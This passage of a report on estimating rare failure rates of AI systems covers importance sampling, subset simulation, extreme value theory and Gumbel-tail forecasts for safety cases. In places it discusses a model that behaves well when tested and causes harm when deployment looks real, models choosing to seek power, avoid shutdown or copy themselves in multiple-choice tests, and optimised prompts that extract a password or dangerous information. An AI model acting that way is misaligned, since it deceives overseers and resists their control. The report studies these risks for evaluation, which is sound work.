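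Yang and colleagues tested this rewriting method on events with known probabilities, and it found none rarer than about 10⁻⁵. They were promoting a competing method, and an extreme readability score may be easier to reach by small rewrites than their events were. Even so, their result is a good reason not to accept the 10⁻¹⁴ estimate without an independent check.

| Study | What varies | Event | Reference | Lowest rate the reference can check |
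|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Prompt | A chosen token comes next | 4.3 billion plain samples | about 10⁻⁹ |
| Kim and colleagues | Names and numbers in a maths problem, and the answers | Wrong majority answer | A billion draws from stored answers | about 10⁻⁴ for the rates reported |
| Angell and colleagues | Answer | Harmful or misaligned answer | 10,000 plain samples per prompt | about 10⁻⁴ |
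| Dorman and colleagues | Answer | Extreme readability or probability | 4.1 million plain samples | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Yang and colleagues | Answer | Events chosen so that their rates could be verified | Separate estimate for each event | about 10⁻⁹ |

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare event through a series of common ones. It needs a score for how close each case comes to failure. Suppose the failure is an absurdly long answer. The tester sends 1,000 random prompts and finds the length that the longest 10% of answers exceed. Those 100 prompts become the starting points for 1,000 new ones, all with answers above that length. The tester then finds the length that the longest 10% of the new answers exceed, and so on. If F₁ to F₆ are the successive lengths to beat, the probability of passing the last one is

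P(F₆) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F₆ given F₅).

If each of six stages has a probability of one in ten, the overall probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Estimating it this way takes about 6,000 answers. If the samples were independent, the typical error would be about 23%, and plain sampling would need around 19 million answers to match that.

The difficult part is generating new prompts whose answers pass a threshold without distorting the original distribution. The tester makes a small random change to a surviving prompt, using a rule that preserves the original probabilities, and keeps the change only if the answer still passes. Otherwise, the tester keeps the old prompt and counts it again. Prompts produced this way resemble one another, so the true error is larger than 23%.

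*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes RareTrap, a system built on this method. The researchers applied it to very long answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to repetitive answers from most of them. The models always chose the most likely next token, so only the prompt varied. RareTrap doesn't need access to a model's internals, which makes it useful to outside assessors.

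Sampling in stages can produce an estimate from as few as 200 answers, but so small a sample can't support a precise figure for a very rare event. If a tester drew 100 answers at each of two stages, and one in ten passed each stage, the estimated failure rate would be 1%. The typical error would be more than 40% of that estimate, even if the samples were independent.

The larger problem is that nothing makes RareTrap's prompts resemble what a person would type. RareTrap draws random numbers, maps them to points in the vocabulary space of a second model, and joins the nearest tokens into a prompt. Using a different second model gives a different probability for the same behaviour. Eshra and colleagues accordingly describe their figures as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The figures can be used to compare how prone models are to runaway answers under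 the same artificial prompts. To get a failure rate for a safety case, a developer would need to replace the prompt distribution with one that matches real use.

### How these estimates go wrong

In the earlier example, the tester knew about three dangerous features. Now suppose the agent also fails whenever a task mentions a certain software library, which happens in four real tasks per million. The tester doesn't know about the library, so mentions of it are as rare in the test as in real use. In 98% of such tests, none of the 4,000 tasks mentions it. The tester then reports a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ with an error of 4%, although the true rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

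In about one test in 500, the estimate is instead about 0.002, almost 400 times too high. This happens when a task mentions the library and has none of the three features. Tasks without those features are more common in real use than in the test, so this failure gets a weight of about 7.8, nearly a million times the weight of the others. Importance sampling is unbiased, so its estimates would average to the true rate over endless repetitions, but a developer may run the test only once and will most likely get the low estimate.

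Testers often check the weights with the effective sample size, which is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. With 999 weights of 1 and one weight of 999, the effective sample size is only about 4, because one case dominates. But this check uses only the cases in the sample. In the 98% of tests that miss the library, all 500 failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 500, the maximum. Mixing in some cases from the original distribution, as Kim and colleagues did, limits how large a weight can become. If 10% of the cases come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents the largest overestimates but doesn't find the missing failures.

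Long outputs make the weights harder to control, because an answer's weight is the product of its per-token ratios. If the original model is 1.1 times as likely as the altered one to produce each token, a 100-token answer has a weight of about 14,000. An agent can produce many thousands of tokens in one task. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and longer conversations, but their experiments cover neither.

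Subset simulation can miss failures too, because its later stages search only near the early survivors. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 contains a string that triggers endless output, while a nearly identical string gets an ordinary answer. The first 1,000 prompts have a 99% chance of not containing the triggering string. The survivors will then be prompts that get long answers for other reasons, and small changes to them will almost never produce the string. The final estimate could be far below 10⁻⁵, although the true failure rate is at least 10⁻⁵. Ten separate runs would have a 90% chance of all missing the string, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

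The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards failure. Answer length can serve as one, but whether an agent deletes a production database can't, because it has no intermediate values. An ideal score would be the probability that the agent will eventually fail, given what it has done so far. Yang and colleagues point out that before the agent's first step, this probability is the failure rate the tester wants to know. They instead guide their search with a signal that is easier to calculate, which works only if the signal leads towards the real failure.

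Both methods also depend on the grader. If the true failure rate is 10⁻⁸ but the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in a million, the estimate will be about 10⁻⁶, however efficient the sampling. A search may also steer towards the grader's mistakes. Dorman and colleagues looked for text that was hard to read, using a formula that rewards long words and long sentences. Their most extreme samples included a character called "Trurururu" and long strings of the syllable "ru", which the formula rated as very advanced reading. As with plain counting, people can remove these false alarms by hand but can't recover failures that the grader missed.

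A developer can reduce these risks by first trying the estimator on events of known frequency, as Yang and colleagues did. The events should resemble the feared failure in length and complexity, because success with single tokens is weak evidence that the estimator will work on a plan that takes a hundred steps. Even if the trial succeeds, the real failure may have a cause that the sampling misses.

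### When nobody can find a failing case

All of these methods need to produce at least one failure. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can work backwards from it. If a failure means outputting one particular code, finding an input that causes it is practically impossible, but the probability of failure is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

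One worrying case is a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test and causes harm only when it has conclusive evidence that the situation is real. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, proposes estimating the chance of such behaviour from the model's internal workings. The method assumes access to a "catastrophe detector", perhaps a weaker but trusted model that judges each proposed action.

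Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when 20 internal features are active at once. An analyst might never see this happen, but could find that each feature is active 1% of the time. If the features were independent, the chance of an alarm would be 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if a single kind of input switched on all 20, the chance could be as high as 1%.

In the more general version, the analyst starts with a distribution of inputs and approximates the distribution of activations in the network's first layer, then uses that to approximate the second layer, and so on until the detector's verdict. The Alignment Research Center considers this layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed and presents it mainly because it is easy to explain. To illustrate the flaw, it describes a network that performs a complicated calculation twice and checks whether the results match. They always do, but an analyst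 who has lost track of how the network computed each result would treat them as two independent coin flips and put the chance of a match at 50%.

The estimates may not need to be accurate to be useful, as long as they can distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one. A deceptive model would sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity, so it should be much more likely to trigger the detector. This approach fails if harmless models trigger false alarms more often than deceptive ones make that mistake, or if the detector can never recognise some catastrophic actions.

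Choosing the inputs is also difficult, because a deceptive model might misbehave only on inputs its testers can't produce, such as ones containing the answer to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve later. The Alignment Research Center hopes to address this by basing the estimate on all the information that went into training the model, but it doesn't yet have a method.

When the group published the proposal, it said that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling in experiments. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive rare-event sampling to the activations of trained language models. It also describes later work by Wu and colleagues that offers guarantees, but only for random networks simple enough to analyse mathematically.

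An estimate from a model's internals can depend on an untested assumption even when all its inputs are measured. The figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ does, because it combines 20 measured frequencies by assuming how they behave together. In a safety case, it would need at least as much scrutiny as a curve fitted to the worst test results, because both depend on a pattern that nobody has observed at rates that low.

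## Forecasting unseen failures from a fitted tail

Even targeted sampling must produce some failures to measure how often they happen. If it produces none, a developer can still try extrapolating from a fitted tail, which requires only a measure of how close each query came to causing a failure. The fitted curve comes from extreme value theory, which engineers and hydrologists have long used to estimate storms and floods worse than any on record. *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* (2018) calls extreme value theory "the art of extrapolation" and compares its two main methods, each of which relies on a theorem.

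### The largest of many draws

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns maxima. Let Mₙ be the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution. Mₙ usually grows with n, so the analyst subtracts a number bₙ and divides by a number aₙ to keep it in a fixed range. If the rescaled maximum settles into a stable distribution (other than a single point), that distribution must belong to one family, the generalized extreme value distributions. With a suitable choice of aₙ and bₙ,

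P((Mₙ − bₙ) ÷ aₙ ≤ x) → exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes exp(−e^(−x)), which is the Gumbel distribution.

*forecasting extreme outcomes*, an introduction to the theorem on the forum LessWrong, compares it to the central limit theorem, which describes the limiting distribution of averages. The theorem is attractive because the analyst doesn't need to know the distribution of the individual draws. But it only describes what the limit must be if there is one, whereas the central limit theorem guarantees a normal limit whenever the variance is finite.

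To use the theorem, an analyst divides a record into blocks, such as years, and fits the distribution to the largest value in each block. This method suits river records in which only the annual maximum levels survive. An AI developer has every test result, so keeping only the largest from each block would discard most of the information about the tail.

### Excesses over a high threshold

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem uses every draw above a threshold u. Under mild conditions, as u rises towards the largest possible value, the amount by which draws exceed u approaches a generalized Pareto distribution:

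P(X − u > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξx ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ is the shape parameter. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) presents both theorems with the same shape parameter, so the two methods describe the same tail. If ξ is negative, the tail is bounded, and no draw can exceed the threshold by more than −σ ÷ ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−x ÷ σ) and the tail is exponential. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavier than exponential, so very large values are much more likely.

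What makes extrapolation possible is that the distribution keeps its form as the threshold rises. If excesses over u follow it exactly, excesses over a higher threshold v do too, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). A curve fitted at one threshold therefore determines the rest of the tail. If a fraction q₀ of draws exceed u, the value that a smaller fraction q exceed is

u + (σ ÷ ξ) × ((q₀ ÷ q)^ξ − 1)

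or u + σ log(q₀ ÷ q) when ξ is zero. (Logarithms here are natural ones.) The table applies this to a threshold that 1% of draws exceed, with σ equal to 1.

| Shape parameter | Excess that one draw in 100,000 passes | Excess that one draw in 100 million passes | Largest possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 0 | 6.9 | 13.8 | none |
| 0.2 | 14.9 | 74.2 | none |

Suppose a catastrophe requires an excess of 10. If the shape parameter is −0.2, it can't happen. If the parameter is zero, it happens about once in two million draws, and if it is 0.2, about once in 24,000.

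The shape parameter ξ is hard to estimate. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives a standard result that the usual estimate has a standard error of about (1 + ξ) ÷ √k for a large number k of excesses. When ξ is near zero, the standard error is about 0.1 for 100 excesses. With ten excesses it would be about 0.3, which is too large to tell the three rows of the table apart.

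### How far out the limit begins

Both theorems describe a limit without specifying how large n or u must be for the limiting formula to be accurate. As Belzile and Davison put it, analysts fit asymptotic models to "non-asymptotic data". Engelke and colleagues point out that, in extrapolation generally, regions without data contain no information, so any guarantee about them needs extra assumptions.

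A distribution's tail can approach its limiting shape slowly. The normal distribution's tail is exponential in the limit, which means a shape parameter of zero. Belzile and Davison give a formula for the value that fits better than zero at a particular level. For the normal distribution, this value is about −0.08 at the level that one draw in 1,000 exceeds, −0.04 at one in a million, and −0.03 at one in a billion.

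The difference matters over a long extrapolation. Suppose an analyst sampling from a normal distribution assumed an exponential tail and fitted it to the values that 1% and 0.1% of draws exceed. The analyst would place the one-in-a-billion value 7.7 standard deviations above the mean, when the correct figure is 6.0. Here the assumption overstates the danger, but it would understate the danger if the true tail were heavier than exponential.

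Forecasts from the same record can differ greatly depending on how far into the tail the fit begins. In *How long should a block be?*, Belzile and Davison (2026) analysed 921 daily maximum gusts from a weather station in Southern California, the strongest of which reached 92 mph. A curve fitted to the daily maxima put the strongest gust in 50 years far above 92 mph. When they instead fitted curves to the maxima of longer blocks, which lie further into the tail, the curves roughly agreed with one another and gave more moderate values.

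### Scoring queries that never caused a failure

To fit a tail, a developer needs a continuous measure of how close each query came to causing a failure, which a list of passes and failures doesn't provide. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, uses the query's elicitation probability p, its chance of producing the specified behaviour. Two queries that the model has refused 100 times each may have p values of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and the second query is much closer to causing a failure.

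If the behaviour is a particular sentence, the researchers can calculate p in a single pass from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. If any useful answer counts, they have to sample many answers and count the fraction that qualify. When p is 10⁻⁵, a million answers contain about ten failures, so measuring 1,000 such queries at a million answers each would take a billion answers. Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed, and the researchers also suggest abandoning queries early if they are unlikely to be among the riskiest.

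A developer can make some predictions from these probabilities without fitting a tail. Angell and colleagues note that if a fraction F of queries have an elicitation probability no higher than some level τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − Fⁿ

They applied this to 7,725 queries (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each), using 30% for evaluation and 70% as the deployment, so the deployment was only a little over twice the size of the evaluation. When the analyst estimates F by counting, the formula works for levels within the observed range. Above the highest observed probability, the estimated F is 1, so the predicted chance is zero however large the deployment. A nonzero prediction there requires an assumption about the tail.

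### Fitting the line

The researchers convert each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a riskier query. A p of 10⁻⁵ gives a score of −2.44, a p of 10⁻³ gives −1.93, and a p of 0.5 gives 0.37. p stays below 1 however high the score goes, so a line fitted to the scores can't produce an impossible probability.

Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. The Gumbel-tail method assumes that, among the highest scores,

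log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. This is the generalized Pareto tail with a shape parameter of zero and a scale of −1 ÷ a. The researchers fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Their text doesn't say what value of S they assign to each score. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the published plot matches a common convention, in which the i-th highest of m scores gets i ÷ (m + 1).

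For a deployment of n queries, the forecast is the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives −log n = aQ + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

The final step converts this score back into a probability, exp(−exp(−Q)).

As an example, suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁵ at the top 1% and 10⁻³ at the top 0.1%. To keep the arithmetic short, we draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to ten scores:

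a = −(6.91 − 4.61) ÷ (2.44 − 1.93) ≈ −4.51

b = −4.61 − (4.51 × 2.44) ≈ −15.62

Q(100,000) = −(11.51 − 15.62) ÷ (−4.51) ≈ −0.91

p = exp(−exp(0.91)) ≈ 0.08

The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the behaviour about 8% of the time, although no query in the evaluation did so more than about once in 1,000 tries.

When the number of queries rises tenfold, the exponent of ten in p goes from −5 to −3, so it is multiplied by 0.6. Along the line, each further tenfold increase multiplies the exponent by 0.6 again.

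| Number of queries | Power of ten | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −5 | 0.00001 | measured |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.001 | measured |
| 10,000 | −1.8 | 0.016 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.08 | 0.083 | forecast |
| 1 million | −0.65 | 0.22 | forecast |
| 1 billion | −0.14 | 0.72 | forecast |

The paper's equation for the forecast has a sign error that would mislead anyone implementing the method from it. The equation has log n − b, but the preceding line implies log n + b, and Schwarzer and Niekum's version has the plus sign. With the minus sign, the forecast for 100,000 queries in the example would be 99.8% instead of 8%, and the formula would give 99% for the worst of the original 1,000 queries, which the evaluation measured at 0.1%. The researchers could hardly have obtained accurate forecasts with the minus sign, so it is almost certainly a misprint.

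### Why the shape parameter is zero

The theorem for maxima allows any shape parameter, so it doesn't justify choosing zero. The researchers support the choice with an analogy to training. As developers train a model with more computing power, the log of its average prediction error falls roughly linearly with the log of the computing power. Taking the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so the highest score might rise linearly with log n, as it does when the tail is Gumbel.

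This is a reason to try a straight line, but it doesn't show that the line continues. The researchers suggest that future work should test how well each type of extreme value distribution fits. Setting the shape parameter to zero spares them from estimating it from ten scores, which would be nearly hopeless, but the forecast then doesn't allow for that value being wrong.

The number of scores is also a compromise. Ten scores out of 1,000 are the top 1% of queries, but ten out of 100 are the top 10%, which may not be far enough into the tail for the limit to apply. Belzile and Davison suggest using at least about 20 excesses to fit a generalized Pareto distribution. Taking 20 from an evaluation of 100 would include a larger number of ordinary queries, so a small evaluation can't provide enough scores that are also extreme enough.

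### Three measures of risk

The researchers forecast three quantities from the fitted line. One is the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which they forecast by converting Q(n) to a probability. Even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would fall below the actual highest value in about 63% of deployments, because each query has a one-in-n chance of exceeding Q(n), and the chance that all n stay below it is about 37%.

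The behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen level. To forecast it, the researchers find the number of queries at which the line reaches that level. In the example, the line reaches one half at about 32 million queries, so about one query in 32 million would produce the behaviour more often than not.

The aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment, is closest to what a safety case needs. The researchers estimate it by simulation, drawing an elicitation probability at random for each query. They use the measured values for most queries and the fitted line for those beyond the evaluation's range.

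Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If the line in the example holds throughout the top 1% of queries, a deployment of 100,000 queries has a better than even chance of at least one failure from that 1% alone, although the worst query fails only about 8% of the time. If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 evaluation queries, the chance of seeing a failure would have been at most slightly over 1%.

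### Forecasts of dangerous instructions

The main experiments tested whether models would reveal information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries to draw out this information. The researchers measured elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each (the version before safety training). They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and tried to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

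The baseline for comparison is a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores. The table gives each measure's average error in orders of magnitude, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| Measure | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (about 50 times) | 2.4 (about 250 times) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 (about 6 times) | 3.7 (about 4,500 times) |
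| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (about 20 times) | 2.5 (about 330 times) |

The Gumbel-tail method clearly did better, but extreme value theory alone wouldn't have predicted this. The maximum of many draws from a normal distribution also approaches a Gumbel distribution, so both methods are compatible with the same limit. The Gumbel-tail method also fits only the ten highest scores, while the other method fits all of them, so the results support concentrating on the tail more than they support a shape parameter of exactly zero.

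For worst-query risk, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Anthropic's summary of *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* gives a higher figure of 86%, which applies to forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

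Some of these misses wouldn't matter. The actual risks went down to around 10⁻⁴⁰, and a developer has no reason to care whether a query's elicitation probability is 10⁻³⁰ or 10⁻³⁵. But the averages combine such cases with ones in which a developer would have released a dangerous model. The researchers also report average absolute errors below 0.02 for worst-query risk, but a forecast of one in a million when the true risk is one in 100 is too low by a factor of 10,000 and has an absolute error of only about 0.01.

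In a safety case, underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk tended to be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this partly to the values of S assigned to the highest scores, which make the forecast rise too quickly on average. But a developer relying on the forecast would still have underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline.

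Increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error in worst-query risk from a factor of about 100 to about 20, but barely improved the baseline. This would be expected if the top ten scores move further into the true tail as the evaluation grows. The longest forecasts had the fewest tests because the 100,000 queries per substance allowed up to nine separate pairs of 1,000 evaluation queries and 10,000 deployment queries, but only one pair of 1,000 and 90,000.

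Chance differences between evaluation sets explain much of the remaining error. Averaging the forecasts of behaviour frequency over all evaluation sets of the same size reduced the error from a factor of about six to about 2.4. A developer would need many evaluation sets to get this improvement, and with that many queries it would be natural to fit one line to all of them instead.

Most of these tests used the probability of a fixed sentence. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as useful if it contained a keyword. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the deployment would be no worse than the evaluation gave an error of about a factor of three.

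That is a good result for a more realistic measure of harm, but it covers much higher probabilities. With 100 answers per query, the smallest nonzero elicitation probability the researchers could record was 1%. The result therefore supports forecasts that a query will go from working occasionally to working often, but it provides little evidence about failures that occur once in a million answers.

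### Forecasts of misaligned choices

A second set of experiments had no hostile users. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set up a model for a job) for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose that option under a given system prompt.

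Across all questions, the average absolute error in worst-query risk was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal baseline, a comparison that Anthropic's summary emphasises. However, many questions were easy to forecast because some prompt in the evaluation had already made the model favour the misaligned option. Developers need a forecast when no prompt has done so, and in those cases the advantage over the baseline was much smaller, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18.

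The method did better at estimating how many system prompts would make the model prefer the misaligned option, with an average error of about one order of magnitude, compared with about four for the baseline. The researchers caution that answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not match how a model behaves on open-ended tasks. An agent that picks "resist the shutdown" from two options hasn't had to think of the idea or work out how to do it.

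### From thousands of queries to billions

The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluations, because the researchers needed to measure the true answer, and for a real deployment that would have meant generating millions or billions of queries. They expect the method to extend to that scale, because a billion queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

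Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice the longest distance tested, although the step looks small on the plot. The experiments also used only 100,000 queries per substance, too few to check a behaviour frequency below about 10⁻⁵. A kind of query that turns up once in ten million would probably have been absent from both the evaluation and the simulated deployment, so the experiments can't show how it would change the fitted line.

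Anthropic's summary compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the risk, because in summer many lakes have a warm upper layer above a zone where the temperature falls steeply, and measurements taken only in the upper layer would miss the drop.

The errors are large even within the tested range. In the earlier example, the developer tolerated a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe over 100 million actions. If aggregate-risk forecasts were wrong by a factor of 20, as they were on average in the experiments, the developer would need a forecast of one in 20,000 to leave room for an underestimate of that size. This assumes that the error doesn't grow between 1,000 queries and 100 million, and an individual forecast might still be wrong by more than the average.

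The experiments also guaranteed that the evaluation queries were representative of the deployment queries, because one model wrote all the queries for each substance from the same instructions. Real users' queries are more varied, and attackers change theirs when they learn what a model refuses. Schwarzer and Niekum later found that the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested on toxic prompts from real users.

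Some uses can tolerate these errors. When searching for the most dangerous query, the researchers also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often right. Its accuracy was 79% when the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude. A wrong choice here wastes some computing time, but a wrong forecast in a safety case could lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

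The researchers suggest continuing to update the forecast after release, using the highest elicitation probabilities in real traffic. This would shorten the extrapolation and make changes in users' behaviour easier to notice. A developer could start with a small release and expand only while the forecast for the next stage stayed within the target, but the forecast for the first stage would still have to rely on the evaluation alone.

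## Checking whether a tail extrapolation can be trusted

Before relying on a fitted tail, a developer needs to know how wrong the forecast could be. Simple arithmetic gives part of the answer, because the forecast is very sensitive to a parameter that is hard to estimate precisely from a small sample.

### How much the shape matters

Suppose 1% of test cases exceed a threshold, and a case causes a catastrophe if it exceeds the threshold by ten times the scale σ. The middle row of the table gives the chance of a catastrophe for three values of the shape parameter. The other rows use smaller or larger multiples of σ.

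| Excess needed, in units of σ | Shape −0.1 | Shape 0 | Shape 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

With 100 cases above the threshold, the shape parameter has a standard error of about 0.1, so data from one of these tails could easily produce an estimate that matches another. The developer couldn't tell whether the catastrophe is impossible or happens once in 100,000 cases. If the target were 10⁻⁶ per case, two of the three tails would meet it and the other would miss it by a factor of ten. Cutting the standard error to 0.01 would take 10,000 cases above the threshold, which would require testing a million cases.

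The ratio between the two estimates also grows with distance. At ten scale units, the catastrophe is about 20 times as likely under the heavier tail as under the exponential tail, and at twenty units it is about 8,000 times as likely.

The Gumbel-tail method avoids estimating the shape by fixing it at zero, but a developer still has to estimate the scale. With 100 cases above the threshold, the scale has a standard error of about 10%. If the true scale is 10% larger than the estimate, the true chance at ten units is 2.5 times the estimated chance.

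### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the errors of the Gumbel-tail method's straight line come from. They split the error into three parts:

forecast − actual highest score ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term

The rank term comes from random variation in which queries the evaluation contains. The method assumes that one query in 1,001 would reach the highest of 1,000 scores. The true fraction varies between samples, and its geometric mean is closer to one in 1,800. The method therefore tends to treat the highest scores as more common than they are, so the line rises too fast and the forecast is usually too high.

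Apart from the tail's scale, this error has the same distribution for every model, which depends on how many scores the line uses and how far it extends. For a line through ten scores and a deployment about 20 times the size of the evaluation, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 2.7 times larger. The scatter matters more than this bias. Even if the tail is perfectly exponential, the typical error is as large as if the developer had misjudged the size of the deployment by a factor of about 25. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias, but they only reduce this factor to about 14, partly because the highest score in a deployment is itself random.

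The curvature term appears when the tail isn't exponential. If the tail is lighter than exponential, the true scores rise more slowly than the line and the forecast is too high. A heavier tail makes them rise faster, so the forecast is too low.

The occupancy term appears when the deployment contains a rare failure mode that the evaluation missed. If a fraction ε of queries belong to that mode, the chance that an evaluation of m queries misses it and a deployment of n queries contains it is

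(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

If a mode accounts for one query in 100,000, there is a 99% chance that an evaluation of 1,000 queries will contain no examples of it and a deployment of a million will contain at least one. If the missing queries score higher than all the others, the forecast is too low by the full difference in scores.

Extrapolation usually overpredicts the failure rate, but a heavier tail or an unseen failure mode can make it underpredict. A more flexible curve may help with a heavy tail, but not with an unseen mode, because the evaluation scores contain no information about it. Missing a mode also always makes the forecast too low, so a high forecast is a better reason to hold a model back than a low forecast is to release it.

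Forecasts based on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The risk score depended on the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. In one example, chosen because its error was large, the riskiest of 2,050 deployment prompts had a 3.2% probability of producing such a reply, about 60 times the forecast from 250 other prompts.

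Other scores from WildChat had differently shaped tails. The forecast was too high on average for four of them, including reply length and a classifier's toxicity rating, and too low for a fifth, the total improbability of the reply's text. So a developer can't assume that a method that gave cautious forecasts for one kind of failure will do the same for another.

### Training a model to fail predictably

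The shape of the tail depends on the model, so training can change it. At each training step, Schwarzer and Niekum randomly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a much larger set that simulated deployment. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the evaluation set and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

A model can also become predictable by becoming worse. In an early run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main experiments therefore used only adjustments that would lower a risk score.

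One of these experiments was a password game in which each prompt was an attempt to make a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reveal a password it had been told never to reveal. About 0.3% of the prompts ended in a string that the researchers had optimised to break the model. An evaluation of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts nearly always contained at least one.

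The other experiment used an agent that had to reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. An evaluation of 96 layouts usually contained none of the layouts with many traps, while a deployment of 1,920 contained about three.

The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on passwords and layouts held out of training. "Correction" means adjusting the forecast with a formula fitted to past errors, and "risk training" means training the model directly to lower its risk scores.

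| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correction alone | under 6 | 6 |
| Risk training | under 6 | 15 |
| Risk training plus correction | under 6 | 26 |
| Forecast training | 60 | 14 |
| Forecast training plus correction | 75 | 52 |

A 60-fold reduction in squared error is roughly an eightfold reduction in the error itself. That is a large improvement, but much of it came from a drastic change to the model. Training lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. It also narrowed the spread of scores, which reduces the forecast error even if the tail is no straighter. In a harder version of the game, the squared error became 185 times smaller, but when Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for the narrower spread, the adjusted squared error was five times larger than before training.

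They also tried a gentler form of training that keeps scores near their original values. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder game and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts, so the error itself fell by about half. Most of this gain remained after adjusting for spread. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 held-out sets of WildChat prompts.

Training a model against a score can make the score a worse measure of danger. The password score covered only the first token of the reply, so a trained model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. Before training, it leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where it did so only after the first token. After training, it leaked the password in none, which puts the leak rate below about one in 2,700 for that mix of prompts.

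The experiments fall far short of what a safety case for a frontier model would need. The largest trained model had eight billion parameters, and the deployments were only 8 to 20 times the size of the evaluations. The method also needs scores for a deployment-sized set of training inputs, and in both main experiments those sets included the rare prompts or layouts. A developer would have no reason to expect accurate forecasts for a failure mode missing from both the evaluation and the training data. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful for repeated forecasts from small evaluations, where it could save a lot of testing.

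### One mechanism for the whole tail

The main objection to extending a fitted tail is that it works only if the same mechanism produces both the observed and the unobserved extremes, the inputs stay the same, and the catastrophe lies further along the continuous scale that the score measures.

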